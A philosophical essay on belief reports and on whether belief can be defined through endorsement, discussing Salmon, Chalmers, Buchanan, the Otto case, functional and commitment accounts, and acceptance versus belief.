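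With this distinction, Salmon can keep Kripke's original principle and reject the strengthened one. He even calls the original principle analytic, meaning true by definition. Roughly, he defines a normal speaker as one who takes a sentence to express what it does express, and sincere assent as assent prompted by believing the proposition one takes the sentence to express. It follows that a normal speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence believes what it expresses.

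This makes the principle secure, but it creates a problem for defining belief through spoken assent. If assent is sincere only when belief prompts it, the definition is circular. Salmon thinks that belief is fundamentally an inward, cognitive assent to the proposition itself. He regards outward assent as a sign of this inward assent and does not try to define belief through it. So his theory and Chalmers's both need an attitude that is more basic than anything people say aloud.

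### Two formulas with the same shape

Salmon and Chalmers both count a belief report as true when something relates the believer to the reported proposition. For Salmon, this is a way of taking the proposition, and the basic attitude is directed at the proposition itself. For Chalmers, it is another, richer proposition, which the believer endorses.

Forbes once suggested that Salmon's theory may be a Fregean theory in different notation. He replaced Salmon's propositions with states of affairs, and the ways of taking them with Fregean propositions that refer to those states of affairs. Branquinho (1990), in *Are Salmon's 'Guises' Disguised Fregean Senses?*, replies that the two theories disagree about which reports are true. He imagines a man who watches Venus at dawn and decides that Phosphorus is a star, then watches it at dusk and decides that Hesperus is a planet, not a star. Salmon must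 count "He believes that Hesperus is a star" as true. Forbes's version supports only the claim that the state of affairs of Hesperus's being a star is one the man believes to obtain, and the ordinary report does not follow from that claim in Forbes's theory.

The same test works for Chalmers, who requires the endorsed content to have a primary intension suited to the speaker's sentence. Without that requirement, any endorsed content about the right objects and properties will do, and his formula gives Salmon's verdicts: the man believes that Hesperus is a star, and Lois believes that Clark Kent is Superman. So the two disagree about one clause, which Chalmers includes in the truth condition of the report and Salmon leaves out. Salmon then has to explain why almost everyone speaks as if it were there.

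Salmon's explanation is that speakers use belief reports to convey how someone takes a proposition, and then mistake what the reports convey for what they literally mean. He compares "Jane became pregnant and she got married", which suggests an order of events that "and" does not express. If Jane married first, someone might wrongly call the sentence false. Stephen Schiffer, a philosopher of language, objected that people who say "Lois doesn't realise that Clark Kent is Superman" think they are speaking the literal truth, so they can't be deliberately saying something false to hint at something else. Salmon agrees that they aren't doing this, but replies that his explanation never required them to.

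That answers Schiffer, but it doesn't make the explanation convincing. The Logic Museum also reprints the abstract of a 2005 paper in which Gary Ostertag raises the problem of negative reports, such as "Lois doesn't believe that Kent flies". Speakers find this true, but a Russellian has to call it false, and Ostertag argues that what speakers convey can't explain the difference. Salmon would probably say that people wrongly infer a lack of belief from Lois's refusal to assent. People could make that mistake, but Salmon has to attribute it to nearly every competent speaker of English, including Lois when she describes herself, so Chalmers has the stronger argument on this point.

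### Reports that don't specify a belief

David Braun states the simplest view in his *Comment on David Chalmers' "Probability and Propositions"*. On this view, propositions are what that-clauses refer to, and in that sense they are the objects of belief. The sentence "Frances believes that Toby Keith is from Oklahoma" identifies a proposition and relates Frances to it.

Kent Bach thinks this picture includes a mistake, which he calls the Specification Assumption. Brogaard quotes it as the assumption that, to be true, a belief report "must specify a proposition the person believes". Bach (2000), in *Do Belief Reports Report Beliefs?*, holds that the truth conditions of belief reports depend on context, and that the reports only describe beliefs. In the same way, telling someone that you own a red car describes the car truly but doesn't tell them which car it is.

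His main evidence is the case of Peter. The clause "that Paderewski had musical talent" fits both what Peter accepts about the pianist and what he rejects about the statesman. If the clause specified a complete belief content, Peter would accept and reject the same content, and we would have to call him irrational. If the clause only describes the content, two different contents may fit it, and the contradiction is only apparent. A speaker can add more words, such as "Paderewski the pianist", but Peter might also take the pianist to be two people. Any report could have this problem if the believer is confused enough.

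One worry is that this makes ordinary reports depend so much on context that they tell us little about the believer.

But the case of Lois and Clark Kent showed that only the report varies. Someone who needs a firm answer can ask about what Lois endorses instead, for instance by asking whether she would be surprised to see the man at the next desk fly. Salmon's account has this variation too, but he places it in what reports convey rather than in what they mean.

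There is also evidence that belief reports depend on context even more than Chalmers's formula allows. Schwarz discusses the example of Pete, who thinks six-year-olds can easily learn tennis but doesn't know that Ann is six. People who know her age may say that Pete believes Ann can easily learn tennis. One explanation is that he would believe it if he knew her age. Schwarz finds this attractive but doubts it is quite right, and raises the case of speakers who are wrong about both Ann's age and Pete's opinions. If such reports are literally true, coordination is too strict a requirement, because Pete need not endorse any content with Ann in it. They would still support a two-level account, since Salmon's formula can't make them true either when Pete has not agreed to the proposition about Ann under any way of taking it. But one could also treat the reports as loose talk.

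### Buchanan's reply to Schiffer

*Schiffer's Puzzle* (Buchanan 2016) develops a view like Bach's in more detail. The puzzle begins with someone who says "I am hungry" and a friend who believes him. Both seem to believe the same thing, which is what he said. Yet to believe it, he must think of himself in the first person, and his friend must think of him in some other way. A Russellian proposition doesn't fit this description, because believing it doesn't require any particular way of thinking of him. A Fregean proposition doesn't fit either, because everyone who believes it must think of him in the same way.

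Buchanan's suggestion on behalf of the Fregean is to separate what people believe from what that-clauses refer to. People believe Fregean propositions, each with its own way of thinking of its subject. That-clauses refer to *types* of Fregean proposition. Buchanan can say truly that his sister Frances believes that Toby Keith is from Oklahoma, although he doesn't know exactly how she thinks of the singer. Even if he did know, his hearers couldn't work it out from his words. So the report is true if

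there is some q such that q is of type T and Frances believes q

where T is the type that the that-clause picks out. In one conversation, T might include every proposition that represents Keith as being from Oklahoma. In another, it might include only those that also represent him as a country singer. Buchanan compares "Mary owns that type of dog", said while pointing at a bulldog. The phrase "that type of dog" refers to a breed, but Mary owns a particular animal.

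This formula has the same shape as the other two, but Buchanan uses "believes" for the deeper state, whereas Chalmers uses it for the relation that the report ascribes. On Buchanan's usage, defining belief through endorsement would only give the deeper state a second name.

Buchanan can separate the two levels and still infer from "Frances believes that Toby Keith is from Oklahoma" that there is something she believes, because his formula requires her to believe at least one proposition of the right type. But he has to deny that the that-clause picks out this proposition. This makes it hard for him to account for arguments such as "Mary believes everything John said; John said that snow is white; so Mary believes that snow is white". On his account, John's saying relates him to a type, but Mary's belief relates her to a member of a type, so no single thing is both said and believed. He admits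 he isn't confident that he can explain why the argument looks valid.

Chalmers's account handles this argument better because, on his view, a belief report relates Mary to the very proposition that the that-clause expresses. If "says" works similarly, "everything John said" can range over propositions that Mary also believes in the reported sense, and the argument is valid as long as the context doesn't change partway through.

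Salmon uses a similar argument against anyone who thinks that names affect the truth of belief reports. In his example, Floyd claims that Superman is mild-mannered, and Lois believes anything Floyd says about Superman, so Lois believes that Superman is mild-mannered. Salmon points out that the premises specify which propositions Lois believes but not how she takes them. If the conclusion were partly about how she takes this proposition, the inference would be invalid.

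But suppose Floyd actually said "Clark Kent is mild-mannered". A speaker who reports this using the name "Superman" is already ignoring the difference between the names, and if we keep ignoring it, the conclusion is true. If we insist on the difference, the conclusion may be false, but the report of what Floyd claimed is false too. The inference therefore holds as long as we apply the same standard throughout. To say this, a defender of Chalmers has to adjust his formula, which ties the appropriate primary intension to the sentence after "that". "Lois believes anything Floyd says" contains no such sentence, so the standard has to come from the conversation.

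### Does the deeper content have to be Fregean?

A Russellian could accept most of this and still reject Fregean contents. Salmon already distinguishes belief from an underlying relation, BEL, and he can fully describe Pierre's state of mind by listing which ways of taking the proposition lead Pierre to agree to it. *Belief Reports and the Property Theory of Content* likewise gives belief reports their own truth conditions while treating the contents of beliefs as properties. So the puzzles about reports don't show that people endorse Fregean propositions.

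The better argument for finer contents comes from reasoning. Kripke changes the story so that Pierre, while still in France, assents only to "Si New York est jolie, Londres est jolie aussi". In London he then assents to "London is not pretty". By disquotation, he believes that if New York is pretty, London is pretty too, and that London is not pretty. Together, these beliefs entail that New York is not pretty. But Pierre would commit a fallacy if he drew that conclusion, because for all he knows, his two thoughts concern different cities.

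If Pierre endorses contents of Chalmers's kind, we should expect this. In some scenarios, both of the contents he endorses are true and New York is pretty, so he has no good argument that it isn't. Salmon has to say that Pierre believes the premises of a valid argument and still shouldn't draw the conclusion. He therefore denies that a rational person who believes something and can deduce a trivial consequence of it is always justified in believing that consequence. He could add a rule that lets Pierre combine premises only when he takes their shared parts in the same way. That rule would probably work, but the ways of taking would then determine which thoughts support one another, which is much of what philosophers wanted contents to do.

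Degrees of confidence raise the same issue. Joan was certain that Hesperus is Hesperus and doubted that Hesperus is Phosphorus. A Russellian can say that she had different credences in one proposition under two ways of taking it. The rules of probability would then have to apply to pairs of a proposition and a way of taking it. Chalmers would conclude that the proposition alone isn't the object of credence. The Russellian can reply that the pair is only a convenient way to describe Joan's state, and that the object of her confidence is still the proposition. By this point, the two sides may disagree only about the word "object".

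Scott Soames, another philosopher in the Russellian tradition, has proposed an intermediate view. *Linguistic Cognition Understanding and Millian Modes of Presentation (2023)* describes ways of thinking of an object that can distinguish two propositions without changing what either represents. Pierre could then endorse one proposition about London and reject another, even though both represent the same city as pretty. This allows fine distinctions among the things people endorse without requiring Fregean senses.

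On Soames's theory, propositions are acts of representing something as being a certain way. According to *Cognitive Propositions (2023)*, to entertain the proposition that something is red is to represent it as red, and to judge that it is red is to do this while "affirming and accepting it as a possible basis for further action". The mention of action gives some indication of what affirming involves, whereas Salmon's description of belief as agreeing to a proposition, assenting to it mentally or approving of it offers little more than synonyms.

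## What endorsing a proposition could consist in

If endorsing a proposition means holding it true, and holding it true means believing it, then defining belief through endorsement only amounts to saying that people believe what they believe. Overgaard and Salice (2019), in *Consciousness, belief, and the group mind hypothesis*, accept something close to this. They use "endorsement" for taking a content to be true, and they think it "well-nigh trivial" that belief requires it, much like the statement that bachelors are unmarried. But they also think it is a real question what endorsement consists in, because people represent many things they don't endorse. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The visual system of someone who has measured the lines may still represent them as unequal, but she herself doesn't take them to be unequal.

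How much the circularity matters depends on what we want from a definition. A *reductive* definition of belief would explain it entirely in other terms, so that someone who didn't know what believing is could use it to identify believers. A non-reductive definition uses a notion closely related to belief, but it can still be informative, as the weather service's definition of "freezing" is. Defining one sort of belief through another could be useful in the same way.

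### Otto's notebook

Chalmers has used endorsement like this himself. In 1998, he and Andy Clark described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When Otto wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as someone with a good memory believes it before recalling it.

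Clark and Chalmers rely on four features of the Otto case, which Aizawa quotes in *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it would be relevant. He can easily get at the information in it. He automatically endorses what he reads there. He also endorsed that information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Two of Aizawa's characters support the idea that endorsement is part of what turns stored information into belief. The first, Dotto, never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although they are always correct. Aizawa thinks Dotto has ordinary memories that he doesn't endorse. In the discussion below Aizawa's post, Daniel Weiskopf replies that Dotto remembers the name in a sense but doesn't believe that it is the person's name, which seems right. A later character, Doubting Dan, recites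 lists of nonsense syllables as accurately as anyone but thinks he is getting them all wrong. Aizawa concludes that trust is irrelevant to memory. He may be correct about memory, but Doubting Dan doesn't *believe* that those syllables were on the list.

A disposition to endorse something on reading it isn't enough for belief, though. Joan trusted her astronomy book, so even before she opened it she was disposed to endorse its statement that Hesperus is Phosphorus, but she didn't yet believe it. Even if she had carried the book everywhere and consulted it whenever she looked at the sky, as constantly as Otto consults his notebook, she still wouldn't seem to believe what was on the pages she hadn't reached. Otto's past endorsement of his entries therefore seems to matter.

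However, past endorsement is hard to defend as a strict requirement. Clark and Chalmers themselves call its status arguable, because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or through tampering with their memories. If a prankster changes Otto's entry to 51st Street, Otto will walk there just as confidently. Tacit beliefs also raise a problem, since most people believe that kangaroos can't fly, although the thought has never crossed their minds. When Aizawa raised this example, Chalmers answered that it counts as a belief partly because it follows from other things one believes. He added that he and Clark were not offering a theory of belief, or even sufficient conditions for it.

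Aizawa also objected that if endorsing is just believing, the appeal to endorsement trivialises the conditions. Chalmers replied that for him and Clark, "endorse = occurrently believe, more or less", and that there is nothing wrong with using occurrent belief to explain standing belief. He is right about that. The definition is non-reductive but informative, because it relates what Otto believes while asleep to what he does when he reads the entry. But we still need to know what makes Otto's reaction to the entry a case of occurrently believing it rather than merely supposing it or wondering about it.

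### Inferring and acting

Endorsing a proposition p might consist in being disposed to infer what follows from p. This account fits Joan well. She is disposed to infer from "Hesperus has no moons" that Phosphorus has none after reading her book, but not before.

But people who don't endorse a proposition can have the same dispositions. Overgaard and Salice point out that anyone trying to work out the implications of p will be disposed to infer them, whether or not she endorses p. To refute the engineer, for example, her sceptical colleague supposes that the bridge will hold, and during the argument the colleague draws every consequence that the engineer would draw.

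The difference is surely that the engineer comes to hold the consequences true, while her colleague draws them only under a supposition. But adding this to the definition would make it circular, because "hold true" is the notion we were trying to define.

An account based on action may work better, because the colleague would not drive a forty-tonne lorry onto the bridge. On a simple version, to endorse p is to be disposed to act as if p were true. But what counts as acting as if p were true depends on what a person wants. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will go to the fridge if she wants a beer, but, as Overgaard and Salice note, perhaps not if her religion forbids alcohol.

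Robert Stalnaker allowed for this by defining belief and desire together. In the passages that Williams, in *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief*, quotes, believing p is being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. Desiring p is being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring p about if one's beliefs were true. Each definition mentions the other state, which looks like another circle. Williams's way of setting out the theory shows why it isn't one. Begin with a person's inner states and give them no labels. An interpretation is then any way of labelling each state as a belief or a desire and assigning it a content. The interpretation is correct if it passes two tests:

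1. If it labels a state as a belief that p, then under optimal conditions the person is in that state only if p is true, and because p, or something that entails p, is true.
2. The person is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy the states it labels as desires, in worlds where the contents of the states it labels as beliefs are true.

Nobody has to know beforehand which states are beliefs, so this is a reductive definition.

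William Alston described a case that causes trouble for accounts based on action. A military commander has to decide where to move his troops without reliable information about the enemy's position. He assumes that the enemy has taken a nearby hill and gives the orders that make most sense if it has. Overgaard and Salice, who report the case, say that his behaviour and behavioural dispositions may be indistinguishable from those of someone who believes that the enemy is on the hill. Yet he may have no settled view about where the enemy is. They conclude that no set of behavioural dispositions is sufficient for endorsement. They add that none is necessary either, because someone determined to hide a belief may be disposed to act consistently as if it were false.

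Shah and Velleman similarly conclude that belief has no motivational role of its own. A state's motivational role, in their terms, is the way it combines with desires to produce action. They say that assuming and supposing also dispose people to behave as if a proposition were true, and that even imagining may do so.

### A wider functional role

These arguments are less damaging than they look, because "acting as if p were true" covers several ways of acting. In *imagination and the motivational view of belief*, O'Brien objects to Velleman that the phrase does not pick out a single motivational role, so a belief and an imagining can both fit it without having the same role. For example, a child who imagines that the bathtub is a boat and a sailor who believes he is in a boat both row and shout orders, but only the sailor will put on a life jacket when water comes over the side.

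Alston's commander gives the same orders that morning as a commander who believed that the enemy held the hill, but his dispositions differ over a wider range of situations and goals. If a scout becomes available, he will probably send the scout to the hill to look, whereas a commander who was sure the enemy was there might send the scout somewhere else. If a neighbouring unit asks where the enemy is, he will say that he doesn't know. He won't be surprised if the hill turns out to be empty, and he wouldn't accept a bet at long odds that it isn't.

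Van Leeuwen's *The Motivational Role of Belief* helps to explain this pattern. He argues that beliefs not only guide action together with desires but are also the "practical ground" of other cognitive attitudes, meaning that they determine whether and when a person acts on what she imagines, for instance. The commander acts on his assumption because he believes that he has to give orders now and that he has no better information. If either belief changed, he would stop acting on the assumption. Beliefs don't need a further belief of this kind in order to guide action.

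On such an account, a person would endorse p if she is in a state that guides what she does as if p were true, whatever she wants, and does so without depending on a further state that lets p guide her for a particular purpose. This excludes the commander. To exclude the engineer's colleague, we can add that when the person draws a conclusion from p, the conclusion comes to guide what she does in the same way. The engineer concludes that the piers will hold and sends the lorry across, whereas her colleague derives the impossible load but doesn't call the emergency services. The addition doesn't need the words "hold true" because it describes what the conclusion goes on to do.

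The man who hides his belief is not a serious problem either, since his desires explain why he acts as if the belief were false. He would act on the belief if he wanted something else badly enough, such as to escape a burning building.

Overgaard and Salice could stipulate that their commander is disposed to react as a believer would in every possible situation, including in what surprises him and what he says to himself. But then it is no longer obvious that he lacks the belief. They hold that endorsing p consists, at least in part, in a disposition to judge consciously that p. If the commander lacks this disposition, he already differs from the believer in how he would answer a question silently to himself.

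### Regulation for truth

The commander also came to his assumption differently from how the engineer came to her belief. She signed the permit because her calculations came out right, while he made his assumption because he needed some basis for his orders. *Aiming at Truth* raises the possibility of characterising belief by both its motivational role and how it is formed. Assumptions and imaginings may move people to act much as beliefs do, and so may "aliefs", Tamar Gendler's word for automatic reactions such as fear on a glass walkway that one knows to be safe. But these states don't depend on evidence as beliefs do.

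Shah and Velleman's account begins from this dependence, which they call being regulated for truth. They use it to pick out belief from a wider group of attitudes that includes assuming and imagining, so the definition doesn't presuppose belief. One of them had earlier defended a version that took the idea that belief aims at truth literally. In that version, a believer regards p as true with the aim of doing so only if p is true. They abandoned it because perception gives people beliefs even when they aren't aiming at anything. They now require only some mechanism that tracks the truth.

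It is hard to say how closely the mechanism that regulates a belief has to track the evidence. If only evidence may affect a belief, then wishful thinking never affects what people believe, and clearly it sometimes does. Shah and Velleman also mention an airline passenger who concludes that his plane won't crash but still believes it will. A looser requirement can count his state as a belief, but it also counts the commander's assumption that the hill is occupied, which he would drop at once if a scout reported that the hill was empty.

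Shah and Velleman give the example of someone who adds up a long column of numbers and gets 1,234. She regards it as true that this is the sum, and her method tends to give true answers, but she says she won't believe it until she has checked. On their view, she is holding a hypothesis. A belief is incorrect whenever it is false, but a false hypothesis becomes incorrect only once its falsity is evident, because people hold hypotheses in order to test them. When she stops checking and settles for the result, she gives it the status of a belief.

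They also need a standard of correctness to explain why, when we ask whether to believe p, we consider only whether p is true. A weak tendency to follow the evidence wouldn't make truth the only relevant consideration, and a tendency strong enough to do so would rule out wishful thinking, which does happen. So they conclude that the concept of belief includes both the standard and the tendency.

Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, distinguishes the claim that a state must respond to evidence to be a belief from the claim that beliefs *ought* to respond to evidence. Shah and Velleman illustrate an unusual consequence of the second kind of claim with a philosopher who has long regarded a colleague as an adversary. This view has survived some chances to prove false, but it also spurs him on in his work, so it could be a belief or just a useful fantasy. Shah and Velleman doubt that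 any fact settles which it is. The philosopher has to decide whether to hold his view to the standard of truth. On their account, believing something is "a property and more", where the extra part is a norm that someone applies.

This is awkward for anyone who wants to base belief reports on endorsement. Joan's endorsing something was supposed to be a fact about Joan, regardless of who describes her. If calling her attitude a belief involves applying a norm to it, the person who describes her affects the deeper level too. A defender could drop the norm and keep the regulated attitude, which Shah and Velleman suspect is what psychologists study anyway. But then the woman's attitude to the unchecked sum counts as a belief unless we find some other difference. One obvious difference is that she wouldn't sign the accounts yet. Regulation for truth is therefore more promising as part of a wider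 functional role than as a definition by itself.

### Commitment

One can also say that believers impose the norm on themselves, instead of having someone apply it from outside. Robert Brandom is among the best-known defenders of the idea that claiming something means taking on a commitment that others can ask one to justify. Pamela Hieronymi applies a similar idea to belief. Singh's *Belief as Commitment to the Truth* quotes her as saying that a person who believes p is committed to p as true, and so is answerable to questions and criticisms that would be answered by considerations bearing on whether p.

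This distinguishes the engineer from her colleague. If an inspector asks why the bridge will hold, the engineer has to produce her calculations or admit that she has no good reason. Her colleague can answer that she was only supposing it. The haulier, who only wants the bridge to hold, doesn't have to justify anything to the inspector.

Answerability doesn't work as a definition, though, because a press officer who announces something she privately doubts is also answerable for it. Singh's objection is that answerability results from committing oneself, which leaves unexplained what a person does, psychologically, to become answerable. He proposes that she exercises a normative power, somewhat as people do when they promise. On his account, to believe p is to represent p as true by subjecting that representation to the standard of being correct if and only if p is true.

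Singh uses this account to separate belief from other attitudes. A lawyer who accepts for the purposes of a trial that his client is innocent violates no standard if the client is guilty, because he has committed only to using the claim where it is useful in court. The same goes for Alston's commander. Singh also insists that the commitment in belief is exclusive, so a person can't add a second standard on which the representation is correct if it makes her happy.

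Another sense of "commitment", in which people are committed to whatever follows from their beliefs, would make trouble for the account. Williams describes Ada, who believes the axioms of arithmetic and also believes, perhaps because of bad testimony, that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. The axioms entail the theorem, so her beliefs contradict one another, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Ada is therefore committed, in this sense, to believing that the moon is made of green cheese, which she obviously doesn't endorse. Singh avoids the problem by distinguishing the commitments that follow from a person's beliefs from the more basic commitment that makes each belief a belief.

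But the basic commitment is hard to find in ordinary cases. Singh grants that someone who comes to believe that it is 65 degrees outside directly wills only that her representation be subject to the standard of truth, not that she become answerable to all these questions. It isn't clear that a person who glances at a thermometer wills even that much, or that a toddler does when she sees a biscuit go into a tin. Shah and Velleman stopped requiring a literal aim because of beliefs like these. Joan's tacit beliefs about the number of planets are even harder to explain this way, since she would need to exercise this power separately for each of infinitely many numbers. Singh could say that Joan only needs a disposition to commit herself, but then he would have to distinguish such dispositions from her disposition to believe whatever her astronomy book says.

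### Self-ascription

Mendelovici's account in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions* is strongest on tacit beliefs. On her account, someone has a standing belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if she is disposed to accept this content as her own when it comes to mind. The disposition counts as ascribing the content to herself, and nothing else has to be in her head beforehand. Joan, for example, would accept that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, and so on, so she believes each of these propositions. Mendelovici calls beliefs fictions because people make them up, and self-verifying because making them up is enough to make them exist.

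The ascriptions must be the subject's own. If Mendelovici stipulates that her pen stands for the person with the longest hair on Earth, it does so only for her and anyone who accepts the stipulation. For the same reason, she denies that an observer could give Joan a belief by interpreting her behaviour.

The self-ascription has to cover the attitude as well as the content, because Joan might also ascribe a desire or a fear to herself. Mendelovici proposes that a person represents the attitude too. To believe p may be to represent p *as true*, and to desire p may be to represent p as good. But someone can entertain the thought that p is true without accepting it. Mendelovici therefore makes taking-as-true the default. On this view, merely to represent p is to take it to be true, and to entertain p is to represent something like "p, which may not be true". This resembles the Spinozan theory,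 on which people believe whatever they think of until they reject it.

Mendelovici notes that there would be a regress if the attitude involved in ascribing something to oneself always came from another self-ascription. To stop it, she says that this attitude must be either the default one or one that the person consciously represents. So she explains standing belief through a person's acceptance of a thought when it occurs to them, much as Clark and Chalmers did with Otto, but she does not reduce that acceptance to self-ascription.

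Her account also excludes beliefs that people would disown. Schwitzgebel describes people who avow racial equality but often act otherwise. On her view, they may have a "trait-belief" that the races are unequal, but not a genuine belief. A trait-belief is a set of dispositions that need not represent anything, and she allows that insects and artificial intelligences could have them too. Someone who wants beliefs to explain behaviour will find this a serious drawback, since the trait-belief alone seems to explain how these people act.

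### Endorsement as a primitive

If every analysis fails, endorsement might be a basic attitude that we can recognise but not define. Kriegel's notion of affirming is like this, and Salmon's mental assent comes close. A primitive notion of endorsement can still be useful, because Chalmers's formula for belief reports works equally well whether or not anyone can define endorsement.

Overgaard and Salice say that treating endorsement as primitive assumes what should be explained, and that it should be a last resort. It also gives us little help with disputed cases. Aizawa describes CLT, a 54-year-old man who couldn't see in most of the left half of his visual field after a stroke. Experimenters played him two tones, flashed a black circle during one of them, and made him choose which. When the circle appeared on his left, he insisted that he "never saw anything", but in one small region he still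 chose correctly more often than chance would predict. Aizawa thinks CLT believes, in a loose sense, that the circle came with a certain tone, but doesn't endorse it. Weiskopf thinks CLT is guessing, and neither believes nor endorses it. If endorsement is primitive, it is hard to see how they could make progress. On a functional account, they could test whether CLT would use the information without being told to guess, or would be surprised to learn that he was wrong.

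### The price of escaping the circle

The functional account is the only one of these that clearly gives a reductive definition, because it defines belief and desire together by what they do. However, Stalnaker's version can't distinguish contents that are true in the same possible worlds. If a person is in some state only when grass is green, she is also in it only when grass is green *and* Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and the test for action doesn't distinguish these contents either. Stalnaker accepts this result and explains the apparent counterexamples as facts about belief reports, but his account then can't account for what Joan learned from her book.

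A defender of Chalmers could use scenarios in place of possible worlds. Before Joan read the book, her behaviour suited scenarios with two bright bodies as well as scenarios with one. For example, she might have pointed her telescope at each light in turn to compare them. Scenarios would probably give the definition fine enough contents, but they depend on the a priori, which brings back the problem of describing good reasoning without mentioning what the reasoner endorses.

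Inconsistent beliefs cause another problem. Ada's beliefs about arithmetic cannot all be true, and a conditional with an impossible antecedent is usually counted as true, so *any* assignment of desires to her would pass Stalnaker's second test. Williams responds by applying the test to separate belief states, each of which is consistent. This requires belief states that we can tell apart, which a purely dispositional theory was supposed not to need.

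The functional account is also vague about how wide the role has to be. It implies that anything with the right organisation endorses things, whatever it is made of, which some philosophers will consider its most serious problem. Adding regulation for truth lets the definition distinguish the engineer's belief from an assumption adopted purely for convenience, and the definition remains reductive as long as we leave out the norm. Singh's commitment account may also avoid circularity, but only if people can exercise the normative power he describes without already believing anything, and it seems to demand too much of toddlers and of anyone who glances at a thermometer. The self-ascription account and Chalmers's remark about Otto explain standing belief through a momentary acceptance that they leave undefined, and anyone who treats endorsement as primitive gives up on a reductive definition.

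## Cases where belief and endorsement seem to come apart

We can test whether believing a proposition is the same as endorsing it even if we can't say what endorsement consists in. They are different if a person can do either without the other, and philosophers have described people who seem to do so. Some psychologists also argue that nobody can understand a claim without believing it, at least for a moment. If they are right, endorsing is not a separate step that comes after understanding.

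### Accepting what one does not believe

A theatre producer thinks her new musical will probably sell out. But when she draws up the budget, she takes it as given that half the seats will be empty every night, and she hires a smaller orchestra to save money. When a friend asks her that same afternoon whether he can wait until the day of the show to buy a ticket, she tells him to book at once.

Philosophers call the producer's attitude to the proposition about the empty seats "acceptance." In 1989 definitions quoted by Overgaard and Salice, L. Jonathan Cohen described accepting a proposition as following a policy of taking it as given, and believing it as being disposed to feel that it is true. In his later book on the subject, Cohen adds that acceptance is voluntary and belief is not. The producer can decide to budget for a half-empty house, but she can't decide to expect one. He also says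 that acceptance is all-or-nothing, whereas belief ranges from an inkling to a feeling of certainty.

Cohen's other contrast is about deduction. If the producer accepts that half the seats will be empty, and sees that this means a loss in the first month, her policy commits her to accepting the loss too. In his view, belief doesn't commit her in this way, so she may believe of each of the two hundred lighting cues that it will go smoothly tonight without believing that all two hundred will.

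Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another. So the producer can rely on the empty seats in her budget and ignore them when she advises her friend. She need not accept everything she believes, and she may accept things she doesn't believe. Bratman also denies that acceptance is mere supposition or pretence, which seems right about the producer, since she signs contracts based on her figure for empty seats.

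She reasons from the proposition that half the seats will be empty, spends money because of it and defends it to her backers, but she doesn't endorse it, because she doesn't hold it true. A full house wouldn't surprise her, and she wouldn't bet on a half-empty one. Like the military commander who assumed that the enemy held the hill, she uses the proposition because of other things she believes, such as that the theatre can't survive an unexpected loss. Her case is therefore not one of endorsement without belief.

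*Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* disputes part of this, arguing that acceptance is distinct from belief but rests on it, "and is therefore a species of belief". The producer's policy does rest on her beliefs about money, but that doesn't make it a species of belief. A promise to repay a loan also rests on beliefs, about the lender and the debt, and it isn't a species of belief either.

The same paper separates believing from holding true, which it describes as an attitude people can have without understanding what they believe. Suppose a physics teacher tells a pupil that entropy never decreases in an isolated system. The pupil will tick "true" in the exam and correct a classmate who says otherwise, but he has almost no idea what entropy is. He certainly endorses the proposition that the teacher's *sentence* is true. Whether he also endorses what the sentence expresses depends on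 how much understanding endorsement requires.

On Chalmers's account, the pupil may think of entropy as whatever his teacher calls "entropy". This picks out the right quantity, so he endorses something with the right Russellian content. A report that he believes entropy never decreases is then true if his way of thinking of entropy suits the speaker's word, and false otherwise. The case is a real difficulty for the view that endorsing a proposition is the same as agreeing to a sentence, but much less of one for a view that distinguishes them.

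### Researchers and their theories

Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think that the moth's bright colours warn predators that it is poisonous. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use the colours to signal to one another. Nobody has yet done behavioural studies of this hypothesis, and Ellie is more confident in the warning theory. But she decides to pursue the signalling theory because few people are working on it. She defends it in print and plans her experiments around it. She sometimes asserts flatly that it is true, though away from work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

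Fleisher's word for Ellie's attitude is "endorsement". In his sense, someone endorses a theory within a field of research only if she meets seven conditions:

1. She is disposed to assert the theory, or to express commitment to it in some other way.
2. She takes herself to have an obligation to defend it.
3. She uses it as a premise in further reasoning.
4. She shapes her research programme partly around it.
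5. Her commitment is resilient.
6. She regards the theory as a live option, which means she doesn't know that it is false.
7. Her aim in endorsing it is to promote healthy inquiry.

The first five apply only within the field. The condition about live options excludes an engineer who uses Newtonian mechanics to build a bridge, because she doesn't expect Newton's theory to turn out true.

Endorsement differs most clearly from belief in its resilience to counterevidence. If Ellie believed the signalling theory and then met strong evidence against it, she ought to give up her belief. Fleisher thinks she may rationally keep *endorsing* the theory, because objections sometimes turn out to be misleading and a field benefits from people who don't abandon an expensive project at the first setback. He calls these extrinsic epistemic reasons, which concern what is good for inquiry and don't support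 the theory itself. He also takes it as a basic principle that it is irrational to believe a proposition if one thinks its negation is more probable. Ellie would violate that principle if her attitude were belief.

The attitude Fleisher calls endorsement is closer to guessing than to holding a theory true. He makes the comparison to guessing himself, and *A Defense of Endorsement* classes the attitude as a form of acceptance. So he doesn't claim that anyone holds a theory true without believing it. A philosopher who says that belief is endorsement therefore doesn't contradict one who says that researchers endorse what they don't believe.

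Ellie's case is still a problem for some accounts of holding true. At work she asserts the theory, draws inferences from it, acts on it and defends it to critics. An account that required only these things would count her as holding it true. But her greater confidence in the rival theory and what she says when nothing professional depends on it both count against that verdict. A definition of endorsement must therefore also consider what a person thinks and says outside her professional role.

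With some philosophical theories, it is harder to tell whether someone believes them. Suppose a metaphysician argues that there are no tables, only particles arranged like tables. She lays the dinner table like anyone else, and would do so whatever she concluded. Fleisher argues that believing philosophical claims is often irrational because philosophers disagree about them so systematically, and that many philosophers have the weaker attitude he describes to their own views. He reports the objection that this makes them spineless, because they lack a stable commitment that extends beyond their work. To find out whether the metaphysician holds her theory true, we could ask how confident she is, or whether she would be surprised if everyone came to agree it was false. In some cases even these questions may have no clear answer, and then it will be just as unclear whether she believes the theory.

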